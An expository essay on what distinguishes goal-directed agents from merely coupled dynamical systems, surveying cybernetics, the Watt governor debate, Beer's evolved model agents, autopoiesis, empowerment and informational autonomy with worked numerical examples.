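# What makes a system an agent with goals rather than a dynamical system coupled to its environment?

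## Coupled systems, feedback and the question of goals

In the broad sense common to philosophy, biology and robotics, an agent is something that acts, such as a person crossing a road, a falcon hunting or, on many accounts, a bacterium swimming towards sugar. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed existing definitions and condensed them into one they hoped nobody would dispute: "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms", within some environment. A norm here is a standard by which what the system does can succeed or fail.

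Every agent is also a physical object and obeys the laws of physics. If those laws determine everything that happens, as Biehl (2018) observes in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, it is hard to see what remains for the agent to make happen. Yet a volume of space with a person in it plainly differs from an empty one, even though the same laws hold in both. We need a reason to say that a bacterium seeks food while a marble merely rolls downhill.

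Philosophers have mostly started from human intentional action, which Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. The literature on bacteria and marbles starts with such simpler systems, and its answers fall roughly into five groups. The first holds that there is nothing to explain beyond the coupling between a thing and its surroundings. The second measures agency as a flow of information, and the third reserves it for systems that keep themselves in existence. The fourth places goals in whichever description of the behaviour works best. The fifth counts as agents only those systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. All five draw on the same few mathematical ideas.

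### States, attractors and coupling

A dynamical system is a set of states with a rule for how they change over time. The state is whatever one must know about the system at a given moment to apply the rule. For a pendulum, this is its angle and speed. A pendulum pushed from rest swings, loses energy to the air and eventually hangs at rest again. A state, or set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances is an attractor. A pencil balanced on its point is also at rest, but the slightest draught topples it, so the upright position is not an attractor.

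Two dynamical systems are coupled when each one's state affects how the other changes. With S for the state of the system and E for the state of its environment, the pair reads:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

The left-hand sides are rates of change, and F and G are the rules that determine them. For a bacterium, S might describe the chemistry inside the cell and E the sugar around it. The sugar changes the cell's chemistry, and the cell changes the sugar around it by swimming and eating.

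The equations keep the same form if S and E are swapped, so that form doesn't show which one acts and which is the environment. The equations also fit a marble and its bowl, since each pushes on the other. Anyone who calls S an agent must therefore justify it by the particular F and G or by something outside the equations.

One common way to bring it in is the perception-action loop, which breaks the exchange into steps:

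environment now → sensor → internal state → action → environment a moment later

The internal state also depends on its own previous value, which gives the system memory, and the environment changes partly on its own. In a house with central heating, the air warms a thermometer, the reading changes the controller's state, the controller adjusts a valve, and a minute later the air temperature has changed slightly. Biehl considers this loop too restrictive for defining agents because it equates the agent with a fixed set of variables, so he looks instead for patterns spread across space and time. The loop is still the usual starting point for describing how a system and its environment affect each other.

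### Influence in bits

To measure how strongly one link in the loop depends on another, researchers borrow from information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable removes from one's uncertainty about another:

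I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

Suppose the sky over a house is sunny or cloudy each minute with equal probability, independently of earlier minutes, and a motorised blind copies the sky's state one minute later. The sky and the blind each have one bit of entropy. The mutual information between them in the same minute is zero, because the blind reflects the previous minute's sky. The mutual information between the sky now and the blind a minute later is one bit.

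Mutual information is symmetrical, so it cannot show a direction of influence. Transfer entropy can, up to a point. It is how much one system's present state tells about another's next state beyond what the other's own present state tells:

TE(X→Y) = H(Y next | Y now) − H(Y next | Y now, X now)

The transfer entropy from sky to blind is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and from blind to sky it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Two lamps that flash on and off in step have one bit of mutual information, because seeing one reveals the state of the other. But the transfer entropy between them is zero in both directions, because each lamp's present state already determines its next.

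Even so, a directional statistical relationship does not establish causation. If a second blind copies the sky two minutes late, the transfer entropy from the first blind to the second is one bit, though neither blind affects the other. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that anyone can infer agency from correlations in time, and add that such measures typically assume stable statistics and only weak nonlinearity.

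### A heated room and a marble

Take a room with a heater. T is the temperature in degrees, T′ is its rate of change per hour, and

T′ = −0.1(T − outside) + 0.9(20 − T)

The first term is the heat lost through the walls. The second is the heat from the heater, which someone has set to 20 degrees and which gives off more heat the further the room is below that. With 0 degrees outside, the equation simplifies to T′ = −(T − 18), so the room warms when below 18, cools when above, and settles at 18. It doesn't hold at 20 because at that temperature the heater would be off while the walls still lost heat. A room that starts at 8 degrees reaches 14.3 after one hour, 16.6 after two and 17.5 after three.

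Now put a marble in a bowl of very thick syrup, with the bottom of the bowl at the 18-centimetre mark on a ruler. The syrup damps the marble so heavily that it creeps back to the bottom without ever rolling past:

x′ = −(x − 18)

This is the same equation. The marble, released at the 8-centimetre mark, passes 14.3 centimetres after one hour, 16.6 after two and 17.5 after three. The two graphs coincide from every starting point, so we cannot distinguish a goal from an equilibrium by the shape of the trajectory.

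Telling the two systems apart requires disturbing them. If the air outside warms by ten degrees, to 10, the room's equation becomes T′ = −(T − 19), and the room settles at 19, only one degree warmer than before. With the heater unplugged, the room would have drifted to the outdoor temperature in both cases and so warmed by all ten degrees. The heater offset the other nine by halving its output, from 1.8 degrees an hour to 0.9. By contrast, if the bowl is moved ten centimetres along the ruler, the marble also moves ten centimetres.

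The choice of intervention matters more than it appears from the numbers. Warm air leaves the marble where it was only because the marble's position doesn't depend on air temperature. A steady sideways push equal in size to the change in the leak would shift the marble by one centimetre, just as the room shifted by one degree. The experiment on the room does show that a separate part varies its activity to offset a change, and that without this part the change would have its full effect. Causal accounts of agency require a more drastic intervention, such as rewiring the heater so that it cools the room.

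### Purpose as negative feedback

In cybernetics, the wartime and post-war science of control in machines and animals, purpose meant the kind of correction the heater makes. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to reduce the difference between their current state and a target.

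*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers only a thing's inputs and outputs, not what it is made of. It counts any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and calls the behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper reserves the word "teleological", or end-directed, for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the margin of error between the thing's current state and its goal determines what it does next.

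"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) counts a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not a clock, because the clock's hands have no final condition to reach, even though somebody built it for a purpose. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological in the paper's strict sense, since it is over before any signal from the prey could correct it. The paper blurs this distinction by adding that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, takes the difference to be that a signal from the goal only triggers the strike, whereas such signals continue to steer teleological behaviour.

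Explaining purpose through feedback was an advance on older talk of final causes, in which a future state seemed to produce its own past, because the error that feedback corrects exists in the present and can drive a motor. Rosenblueth and colleagues also drew a medical hypothesis from this account. A machine with badly damped feedback overcorrects and swings ever more widely. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands oscillate more and more as they bring a glass to the mouth, and proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

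### Too many goals and too few

Taylor (1950) raised the first objections in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, including that on the 1943 definition a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones is "behaving". Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. Their revision was broader, and according to Nahas it allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel as examples. A compass needle has the same kind of dynamics as a marble in a bowl.

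Later defenders, chiefly the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, restated the idea in terms of two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) describes in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise throw it off course. A falcon chasing prey has both properties, but so does the marble, which reaches the bottom from any side and returns when pushed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel conceded that without a further condition, nearly every process would count as goal-directed.

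Nagel first required that independent variables govern a goal-directed system. Bedau answers with a pendulum on a rubber band that lengthens and shortens with the local temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, but the system is still only a pendulum. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help, because a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has them. Nagel later required that the balance between disturbance and correction come from the way the system is put together and not from the laws of nature alone, which is close to the experiment on the heated room. For example, a Watt governor is a pair of spinning weights that throttles a steam engine as it speeds up. If it is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms. Bedau replies that the equilibrium of a marble in a bowl also depends on a structure, since the marble stops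 coming back if the bowl is shattered.

That reply means that finding a removable part that does the correcting is not enough to distinguish the heater from the bowl. Saying that the heater works by feedback and the bowl doesn't also helps little, because the marble's −(x − 18) has the form of an error signal. In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) complained that both critics and defenders of the 1943 paper had largely accepted the concept on intuition. Bedau argues that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value.

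The account also leaves out behavior that fails to reach its goal. A machine may overshoot forever, or someone may hunt for a pin in a house that contains no pins, so that no signals can come from the goal. Tugby calls this the problem of failure and illustrates it with the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat's posture is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse.

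The natural remedy, defining the cat's goal by what it would have done, faces counterexamples. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and nobody thinks it was crouching there for cream. If its owner had produced salmon just as the mouse came out, the cat would have let the mouse go, although it had been after the mouse all along. Adding "unless something gets in the way" does not help if an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the outcome, because the claim is then true of everything. Tugby does not claim that a satisfactory formula is impossible, but suggests taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that no such formula can replace.

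### What the system is, what it does, and what it is after

Part of the trouble is that feedback was used to answer several questions at once. Barandiaran and colleagues find three such questions in their own wording and turn each into a condition that an agent must meet.

One question is what counts as the system. The equations for S and E assume a boundary between them, but observers can draw boundaries almost anywhere. A table, a lamp and a pen can count as a "workplace" if an observer finds that grouping useful. In the heated room, the system might be the heater alone, the heater with its thermometer, or the whole house.

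Another question is what makes the activity the system's own. Rosenblueth and colleagues classified a bird's soaring flight as passive behaviour because the energy stays outside the bird. But Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a gliding bird steering on the wind with tiny movements does seem to be acting, so supplying the energy can't be what matters.

The last makes an outcome the system's goal. The room settles at 18 degrees although the dial is set to 20, so even here the attractor and the apparent goal differ. A person chose 20 because they wanted a warm room. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Nahas discusses, accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out.

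Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. For example, Biehl's thesis proposes formal definitions of an entity, its actions and its perceptions, but does not define goal pursuit.

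## The dynamical view that coupling explains behaviour without goals

Suppose we know F and G, the rules for how a bacterium and the water around it change, and the state of both at noon. We can then predict where the bacterium will be a minute later, and where it would have been if the sugar had been elsewhere. Saying that the bacterium is looking for food adds nothing to these predictions and might make them less accurate. In the heated room example, someone reasoning from the room's "goal" would have expected 20 degrees, but the equation gave 18.

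The argument also applies to disturbances, since the equations include what happens when somebody unplugs the heater. It also applies to why the bacterium has this particular F, because the explanation is a long history of earlier bacteria, which is again a matter of states and how they changed. "It wants the sugar" is also a poor guide to when and how a bacterium will miss the sugar, whereas a good enough dynamical model would predict those misses.

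Nobody has equations this complete for a bacterium, so defenders of the view have mostly argued from machines and simulations simple enough to describe fully with equations. They have also mostly argued against representations, which are inner states that stand for things outside the system. This matters for goals because one natural way to give a machine a goal is to store a description of an end state in it and have it compare the world with that description. If a machine can regulate something without storing or comparing anything, we don't need a goal of that sort to explain what it does.

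### The Watt governor

A steam engine's speed varies with the fire and the workload. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder imagined a computational device for keeping it steady. The device would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again.

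James Watt's governor does the job with none of these steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle, from which hang two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows, the arms sink and the valve opens again. The arms obey this equation:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

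Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine speed is ω, and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The other constants are gravity g, the arm length l and the friction r in the hinges. The terms on the right-hand side represent the spin throwing the arms outwards, gravity pulling them back down and friction damping their movement.

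When the arms are disconnected from the valve and the engine runs at a fixed speed, the arms settle where θ′ and θ″ are zero. Unless they hang straight down, their angle then satisfies cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees when the spindle turns sixty times a minute, and at about 44 degrees when it turns fifty times. Below roughly 42 turns a minute, they hang straight down.

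Once someone reconnects the valve, ω is no longer fixed. Its rate of change depends on the valve, the valve depends on θ, and θ depends on ω through the equation above. Van Gelder only sketched the engine's equation, but his argument depends only on this loop.

Van Gelder thought it misleading to say that the arm angle represents the engine speed. He pointed out that engineers explain governors without mentioning representations, and that a mere correlation between angle and speed wouldn't make one stand in for the other. Strictly speaking, the two correlate only at equilibrium, because the arms lag behind the engine. His main reason was that angle and speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". He concluded that "standing in for" is too simple a relation to capture this, and that the mathematics of coupled systems is the right tool.

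The philosopher William Bechtel answers these reasons in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He argues that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. The valve can't use the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to turn that speed into something that could move the valve. Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough, but says the arms' angle stands in for the speed because another part of the machine uses it that way. In his view, the lag only means that the representation is slightly out of date. He also sees no reason why one thing can't stand in for another while changing it.

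Bechtel seems right about the lag and the mutual influence. A helmsman steers by a compass reading, and the reading still stands for the ship's heading even though the steering changes it. But van Gelder's contrast with the computational device still holds, because the governor stores no figure for the desired speed and never compares two numbers. Tonneau suggests that the two philosophers probably had different conceptions of representation, which would explain why neither persuaded the other.

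On Bechtel's account, a state represents something only if its function is to carry that information, and it gets this function from the process that put it there, such as design or natural selection. A governor assembled by chance in a scrapyard would obey the same equation but represent nothing, because it would lack that history. Neither Bechtel nor van Gelder asks whether steady running is the governor's own goal, since Watt's wishes settle what it is for. Later interpretations of the governor don't address this question either, including one based on the free energy principle that describes it as performing a kind of inference.

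### An evolved agent that catches circles

Few people would credit a governor with goals, but Beer studied something closer to an animal in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). The framework comes from Beer's earlier paper, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent–Environment Interaction* (1995), which treats an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that together form a larger one. In this framework, behaviour is a path taken by the larger system, so the nervous system doesn't produce it alone.

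The agent in the 2003 paper is a simulated disc, 30 units wide, that slides left and right while objects fall towards it. Seven rays fan out above it across an angle of 30 degrees, and the closer the object a ray hits, the stronger its signal. Seven sensory neurons pass these signals to five interneurons, which drive two motor neurons that push the disc in opposite directions. The model has sixteen variables, one for the activity of each of the fourteen neurons and two for the object's coordinates.

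Beer evolved the agent's behaviour instead of programming it. An evolutionary algorithm varied the neurons' connection strengths and other properties, and favoured networks that scored well over 24 trials. An agent scored higher the closer it was to a circle, or the further it was from a diamond, when the object finished falling. Seven of the fourteen runs produced agents that averaged above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 new ones with random starting positions.

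This agent first centres the object above itself and then sweeps from side to side beneath it. The sweeps shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but if it is a diamond, the agent eventually makes one large movement away. Beer removed corners from the diamonds to find out which features mattered. A single corner on either side was enough to make the agent move away, while the bottom corner made almost no difference. Width was the main cue, with a boundary at about 33 units between the objects the agent mostly caught and those it mostly avoided.

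Beer also tried to find when the agent decided by swapping a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. If the agent decided at a definite point, a swap after that point would have had no effect. Instead, the agent seemed to alternate between being committed and uncommitted until late in the fall.

To explain this, Beer calculated the velocity the agent would settle into if the object were held still at each possible position. In some regions the network drives the agent towards the object, in others away from it, and in a patch near the middle it brings the agent to rest. The neurons take time to respond, so the agent keeps overshooting, which produces the sweeps. With a circle, the agent eventually loses momentum inside the central patch and stays there. With a diamond, which is wider, the surrounding regions of avoidance are larger and push the agent aside before it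 can settle.

The map also explained why the agent often caught diamonds about 40 units wide, well past the boundary. Their paths met the central patch one sweep earlier than a circle's did. Beer reasoned that still wider diamonds should meet it even earlier, and correctly predicted that the agent would catch diamonds in two more ranges of width, which it had never encountered. Beer also predicted that briefly cutting one connection between two interneurons during the last sweep would make the agent avoid circles, and it did.

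Nobody would have reached these predictions by assuming that the agent wants circles. That assumption also would not suggest that the agent has to catch a diamond dropped exactly above its centre. In that position the body, network and object are perfectly symmetrical, so nothing can move the agent to either side. If an object hangs motionless very close to the agent, the usual behaviour reverses, and the agent centres diamonds and avoids circles. Beer found no neurons that detect circles or corners, and no pattern of activity that represents width.

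This is the best evidence for the view that coupling can explain behaviour, though it comes from one small simulated agent, and Beer had not yet checked how far the analysis generalises to others. Beer traced the behaviour down to individual neurons, so the work doesn't show that coupled systems resist division into parts. Zednik (2011) also argues that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, much as other explanations in cognitive science do. Beer describes what evolved as "dynamics for a purpose" and does not conclude that purposes are an illusion.

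### Two analyses of one agent

In *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015), Beer and Paul Williams analysed an agent whose task requires memory. Two objects fall one after the other, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise.

For the informational analysis, they calculated the mutual information between each neuron's activity and the size of the first object at each moment across many trials. This let them trace information about size through the network and find where it remained after the object had gone. They repeated the analysis for the relative size of the two objects. One neuron carried the most information about relative size when the paths leading to catching and avoiding were furthest apart.

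The dynamical analysis explains how the paths diverge. Beer and Williams held the sensory signals fixed at their values from successive moments and worked out where the network would settle. Early in the second fall, the network has one attractor and moves toward it in every trial. As the object gets closer, this attractor gives way to two, a change known as a bifurcation. One leads to catching and the other to avoiding, and the network's state at that point determines which one it approaches.

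The two results fit together in time, but neither summarizes the other. Mutual information is calculated from a neuron's activity across trials with objects of different sizes, so it can't be calculated for a single trial, whereas a path through the network's states belongs to one trial. The dynamical analysis can therefore explain why the agent moved aside on a particular occasion, while the information analysis shows what a neuron's activity distinguishes. Neither analysis identifies a goal, though. Beer and Williams measured information about relative size because they had set a task in which relative size mattered.

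### Perception without an inner model

The philosopher Anthony Chemero, in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), extends the dynamical approach to animals and people. Embodied theories of the mind attribute to the body and its surroundings some of what psychologists had attributed to the brain, but many still include representations. Chemero's theory does not, which the blog post *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011) calls the "radical" part of his position. The post adds that psychologists generally assume representations exist because they assume the senses provide too little information. Chemero draws instead on the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who held that the light reaching a moving animal is rich enough to guide what it does. Chemero asks what we gain by calling a variable in a dynamical model a representation once the model accounts for the behaviour.

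A fielder, for example, could reach a high ball without predicting where it will land. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that, ignoring air resistance, the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon grows at a constant rate for anyone standing where the ball will land. If the growth speeds up, the ball will pass overhead, and if the growth slows down, the ball will fall short. So the fielder could reach the right place by moving backwards or forwards to keep the rate constant.

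A fielder who uses optical information to reach the ball doesn't need an inner model of its flight, but may still need a goal. A picnicker could use the same information to get out of the way. That information doesn't determine whether a person runs towards the ball or away from it, and the natural explanation of the difference is that only the fielder wants to catch it. A strict dynamicist would say that the two people are simply in different states.

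### Living things that drift

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing, meaning that each is a network of processes that makes the components it needs to continue. They concluded that living systems have no purposes, and that a purpose belongs to an observer's description of how an organism relates to its surroundings. Varela later came to accept that organisms have natural purposes.

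In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) explains adaptation, which can look purposeful, as the result of structural coupling. The surroundings trigger changes in an organism, but the organism's own structure determines what those changes are. When someone takes up rowing, for example, the oar rubs their palms and the skin thickens because its structure responds to rubbing that way, without any goal of protecting the hand. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a compendium of Maturana's terms, distinguishes adaptation within one lifetime from adaptation over many generations. In both, structures persist when they allow the organism to keep producing itself.

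Maturana and Varela called the long-run version of this process natural drift. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987) they compared it to drops of water running down from a hilltop. Each drop follows a route shaped by the stones and dips it meets, without having the valley as a goal. Elsewhere Maturana likened an organism to a pilot who lands in darkness by keeping the instrument readings within limits. Friends on the ground praise the landing, but it exists only for them, as observers who see the plane and the runway together. The comparison supports Maturana's view less than he intended, because the pilot does have the goal of keeping the readings within limits.

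The philosopher Mario Villalobos has defended Maturana's position in detail. In *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind* (2014), he argues for what he calls strict naturalism, the view that living things are more complicated than rivers and stars but not different in kind. On this view, if physics doesn't credit a river with purposes or norms, biology shouldn't credit a bacterium with them. In *Living systems* (2015), Villalobos and David Ward ask whether organisms differ so radically from the rest of nature that we need the language of purpose to explain them. They find Maturana's theory consistent but see a tension within enactivism, which grew out of it and treats organisms as directed at their environments. Both theories start from the idea that a living system is a closed network, in which activity leads only to more activity of the same network, and it is hard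 to see how such a network could be directed at anything outside it.

Consistency is an advantage, but a theory can be consistent because it leaves out the difficult part. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that Maturana doesn't have to leave out anticipation, as when an animal stores food before winter. They identify structural coupling with the historical process by which part of an organism comes to mirror the dynamics of its environment, so that the organism can respond to what is about to happen. If they are right, anticipation doesn't by itself require a purpose.

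### Different routes and failures

A dynamical account easily explains why one system reaches the same state from many starting points, because that state is an attractor. It has more trouble explaining why different systems reach the same outcome by different means. In a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer reported that evolved agents solved the task of comparing two objects in two ways, some relying heavily on their bodies and others hardly at all. If we look only at each agent's equations, it seems a coincidence that they all catch the smaller object.

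The networks all catch the smaller object because the same scoring rule selected them. A defender of the dynamical view can treat the evolutionary process as another dynamical system, in which low-scoring networks disappear, and so explain the shared behaviour without supposing that any agent wanted anything. But the defender still has to mention catching the smaller object, because that earned the points, and a list of neurons and connections doesn't include that description.

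The dynamical view has more trouble explaining failure. When the agent avoids a circle or catches a diamond, Beer calls this an "error in dynamics", in which the agent and its environment lose synchronisation. But two clocks that drift apart also lose synchronisation, and this is an error only if somebody needed them to agree. In the simulation, the scoring rule determines what counts as an error. If Beer had reversed the rule after the agent evolved, so that it earned points for ending up close to diamonds and far from circles, its score would have fallen from 97% to 3% even though every path stayed the same.

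Bacteria have no scoring rule that defines success or failure. Barandiaran and Moreno make a related complaint in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, that dynamical theories of mind have helped to explain how cognitive agents work but have not said enough about what makes something cognitive at all. Maturana would answer that nature contains no failures for a theory to explain. A bacterium that swims into poison and disintegrates is following its chemistry just as much as one that reaches sugar. By the same reasoning, a doctor who says that a patient's heart is failing is describing what people want from hearts. Anyone who doubts this has to identify something about the bacterium or the heart, not just about its observers, that makes one outcome worse than the other.

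## Information measures of agency in the perception-action loop

Beer and Williams knew what to measure because they had set their agent's task. Other researchers have looked for quantities that anyone could compute from a system and its surroundings without naming a task. Such a quantity would answer Maturana's claim that purposes exist only in an observer's description if it were low for a marble and high for a bacterium because the bacterium is pursuing a goal. The candidates include how much a system could affect what it later senses, how far it determines its own next state, and how much of its information about its surroundings helps it continue to exist.

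### Empowerment

Is it better to own a corkscrew or not? Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, expect most people to say yes, even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had turned this idea into a measure in 2005. Empowerment is the most information a system's possible actions could carry into its later sensor readings or states:

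empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S later)

Here A is a sequence of actions of a chosen length, S later is what the sensors register when the sequence ends, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. Such a maximum is called a channel capacity, the most information a transmitter can send over a noisy line by choosing its signals well. The system's actuators are the transmitter, its sensors are the receiver, and the world between them is the line.

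Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west or stay put at each step, and senses which cell it is in. Nothing is random, so each sequence of moves leads to one cell, and the channel capacity, which is the robot's empowerment, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. In the open, the robot can reach 5 cells in one step (log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits) and 13 in two (3.70 bits). In a corner, it can reach only 3 cells in one step (1.58 bits) and 6 in two (2.58 bits).

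Empowerment doesn't depend on how a robot actually chooses its moves, because the formula takes the maximum over all the ways it could choose them. If a robot in the open picks each move at random, 5 of the 25 possible two-step sequences bring it back to where it started, but only one takes it two cells north. Its moves then carry 3.54 bits of information about where it ends up, and it would have to favour the rarer destinations to reach the maximum of 3.70. The moves of a robot that always walks north carry no information, because they never vary. Both robots still have an empowerment of 3.70 bits.

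Empowerment therefore describes what a system could do, not what it pursues. If there is food in the corner, a robot heading for it, a robot fleeing from it and a robot that never moves all have the same empowerment when they stand on the same cell. The first robot's two-step empowerment falls from 3.70 to 2.58 bits as it reaches the food. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out, the maximising choice of actions only serves to score a state, and the formula contains no variable for a goal. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of a body in its surroundings, which a particular controller may exploit well or badly. A heater with four settings that lead to four distinguishable temperatures has two bits of empowerment even if it is wired to come on only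 when the room is already too hot.

Something like an aim enters the calculation through the modeller's choice of sensor. If the robot could sense only which column it was in, its two-step empowerment in the open would drop from 3.70 to 2.32 bits, because it could tell only five outcomes apart. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so it can't perceive the effect of pushing. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor picks out the parts of the future that the agent "seeks to control". Taken literally, that phrase means the modeller decides what the agent cares about before calculating anything.

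The original formula for empowerment fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) builds on a later version in which each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far, so an animal crossing a windy field can correct its course. This only enlarges the range of things the animal could do, and the maximum still doesn't depend on which of them it actually does.

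Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. This behaviour would lead a robot out of the corner and into the open. It would also lead an organism to avoid death, since a dead organism can't affect what it senses. They say that existing work doesn't establish the hypothesis. Even if it is true, it doesn't explain organisms' specific goals. We would have to test it by watching what organisms do, because a high empowerment score is equally compatible with seeking empowerment and with reaching it by chance.

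One could instead measure the influence a system is actually having. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trained a small neural network to predict a signal with four channels, one of which changed with the network's own actions. Ye's "agency gain" is how much a predictor's error increases when it isn't given the action. Suppose a coin toss sets the action to +1 or −1, and the action shifts the channel by twice its value. A predictor without the action then misses by 2 every time, which adds 4 to its squared error. The agency gain is large even though the actions are random and serve no goal. This is consistent with Ye's definition of agency as the capacity to influence one's observations, but it shows that a system can have that influence without pursuing a goal.

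### Informational autonomy

A glove puppet influences its surroundings, but the hand inside decides what it does. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, wanted to measure the degree to which a system, and not its environment, determines the system's next state. They proposed two formulas for different circumstances:

A* = I(S next; S now)

A = I(S next; S now | E now and earlier)

A* measures all the information that the system's present state provides about its next state. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend it for a system that fully controls its environment. A measures only the information that the present state adds when the environment's history is already known, and it is meant for a system that cannot influence its environment at all.

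The motorised blind that copies the sky one minute late shows why the environment's history matters. If the weather now changes slowly, so that the sky stays the same from one minute to the next nine times out of ten, the blind's consecutive states share 0.53 bits of information, and A* is 0.53. But the blind has no memory, and all of that persistence comes from the sky. Given the sky's history, the blind's present state adds no information about its next state, so A is correctly zero.

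The second formula also deals with randomness. We can rewrite it as a difference:

A = H(S next | E) − H(S next | S now, E)

where E stands for the environment's present and past states. The first term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who watches only the environment, a quantity called non-heteronomy, meaning that the environment doesn't dictate what the system does. A coin tossed every minute scores a full bit on this term. The second term subtracts the bit again, because knowing how the coin landed last time doesn't help to predict the next toss either.

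Non-heteronomy is close to a formal notion of action. In Biehl and Polani (2017), *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, an entity acts if another entity could have occupied its place in exactly the same environment and had a different next state. Biehl and Polani showed that action in this sense implies non-heteronomy. Their definition doesn't require actions to have a purpose, so random events can count as actions unless the choice of entities or some future definition of goal-directedness rules them out.

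A more serious problem arises when a system and its environment share a history. The two lamps in Section 1 flash on and off in step. If we call one the system and the other its environment, A* is one bit, because the system lamp's present state determines its next state. A is zero, because watching the other lamp is already enough to predict that next state. A* is right if the system lamp has its own timer, and A is right if it is wired to do the opposite of what the other lamp did a moment earlier. Both arrangements produce the same flashes, so no record of them, however long, could show which measure is right.

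Bertschinger and colleagues therefore proposed a causal version of the measure for cases where we know how the parts interact. If we hold the second lamp on, a lamp with its own timer keeps flashing, while the wired lamp goes out and stays out. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, explains that a system may pass through only some of its possible states during observation, so a value calculated from observation depends on the task and surroundings as well as on the system. An experimenter who sets the system to each possible state in turn can find out how it would respond in all of them.

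Intervention doesn't help with every case. For example, a lamp might have a push button that switches it between on and off, which someone presses at random half the time. Neither the lamp's present state nor the button alone gives any information about the lamp's next state, but together they determine it completely. Here A* is zero and A is one bit. Information theorists call this synergy, and Bertschinger and colleagues concede that nobody can assign the cause to the lamp or the button alone. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) has the same difficulty because it uses the two formulas to ask what counts as a biological individual.

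Informational autonomy is a poor guide to goals, even where it is easy to calculate. An hour hand that jumps between 12 positions has an autonomy of log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits whatever happens around it, because each position determines the next. Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that a clock has any purpose, and its autonomy gives us no reason to disagree.

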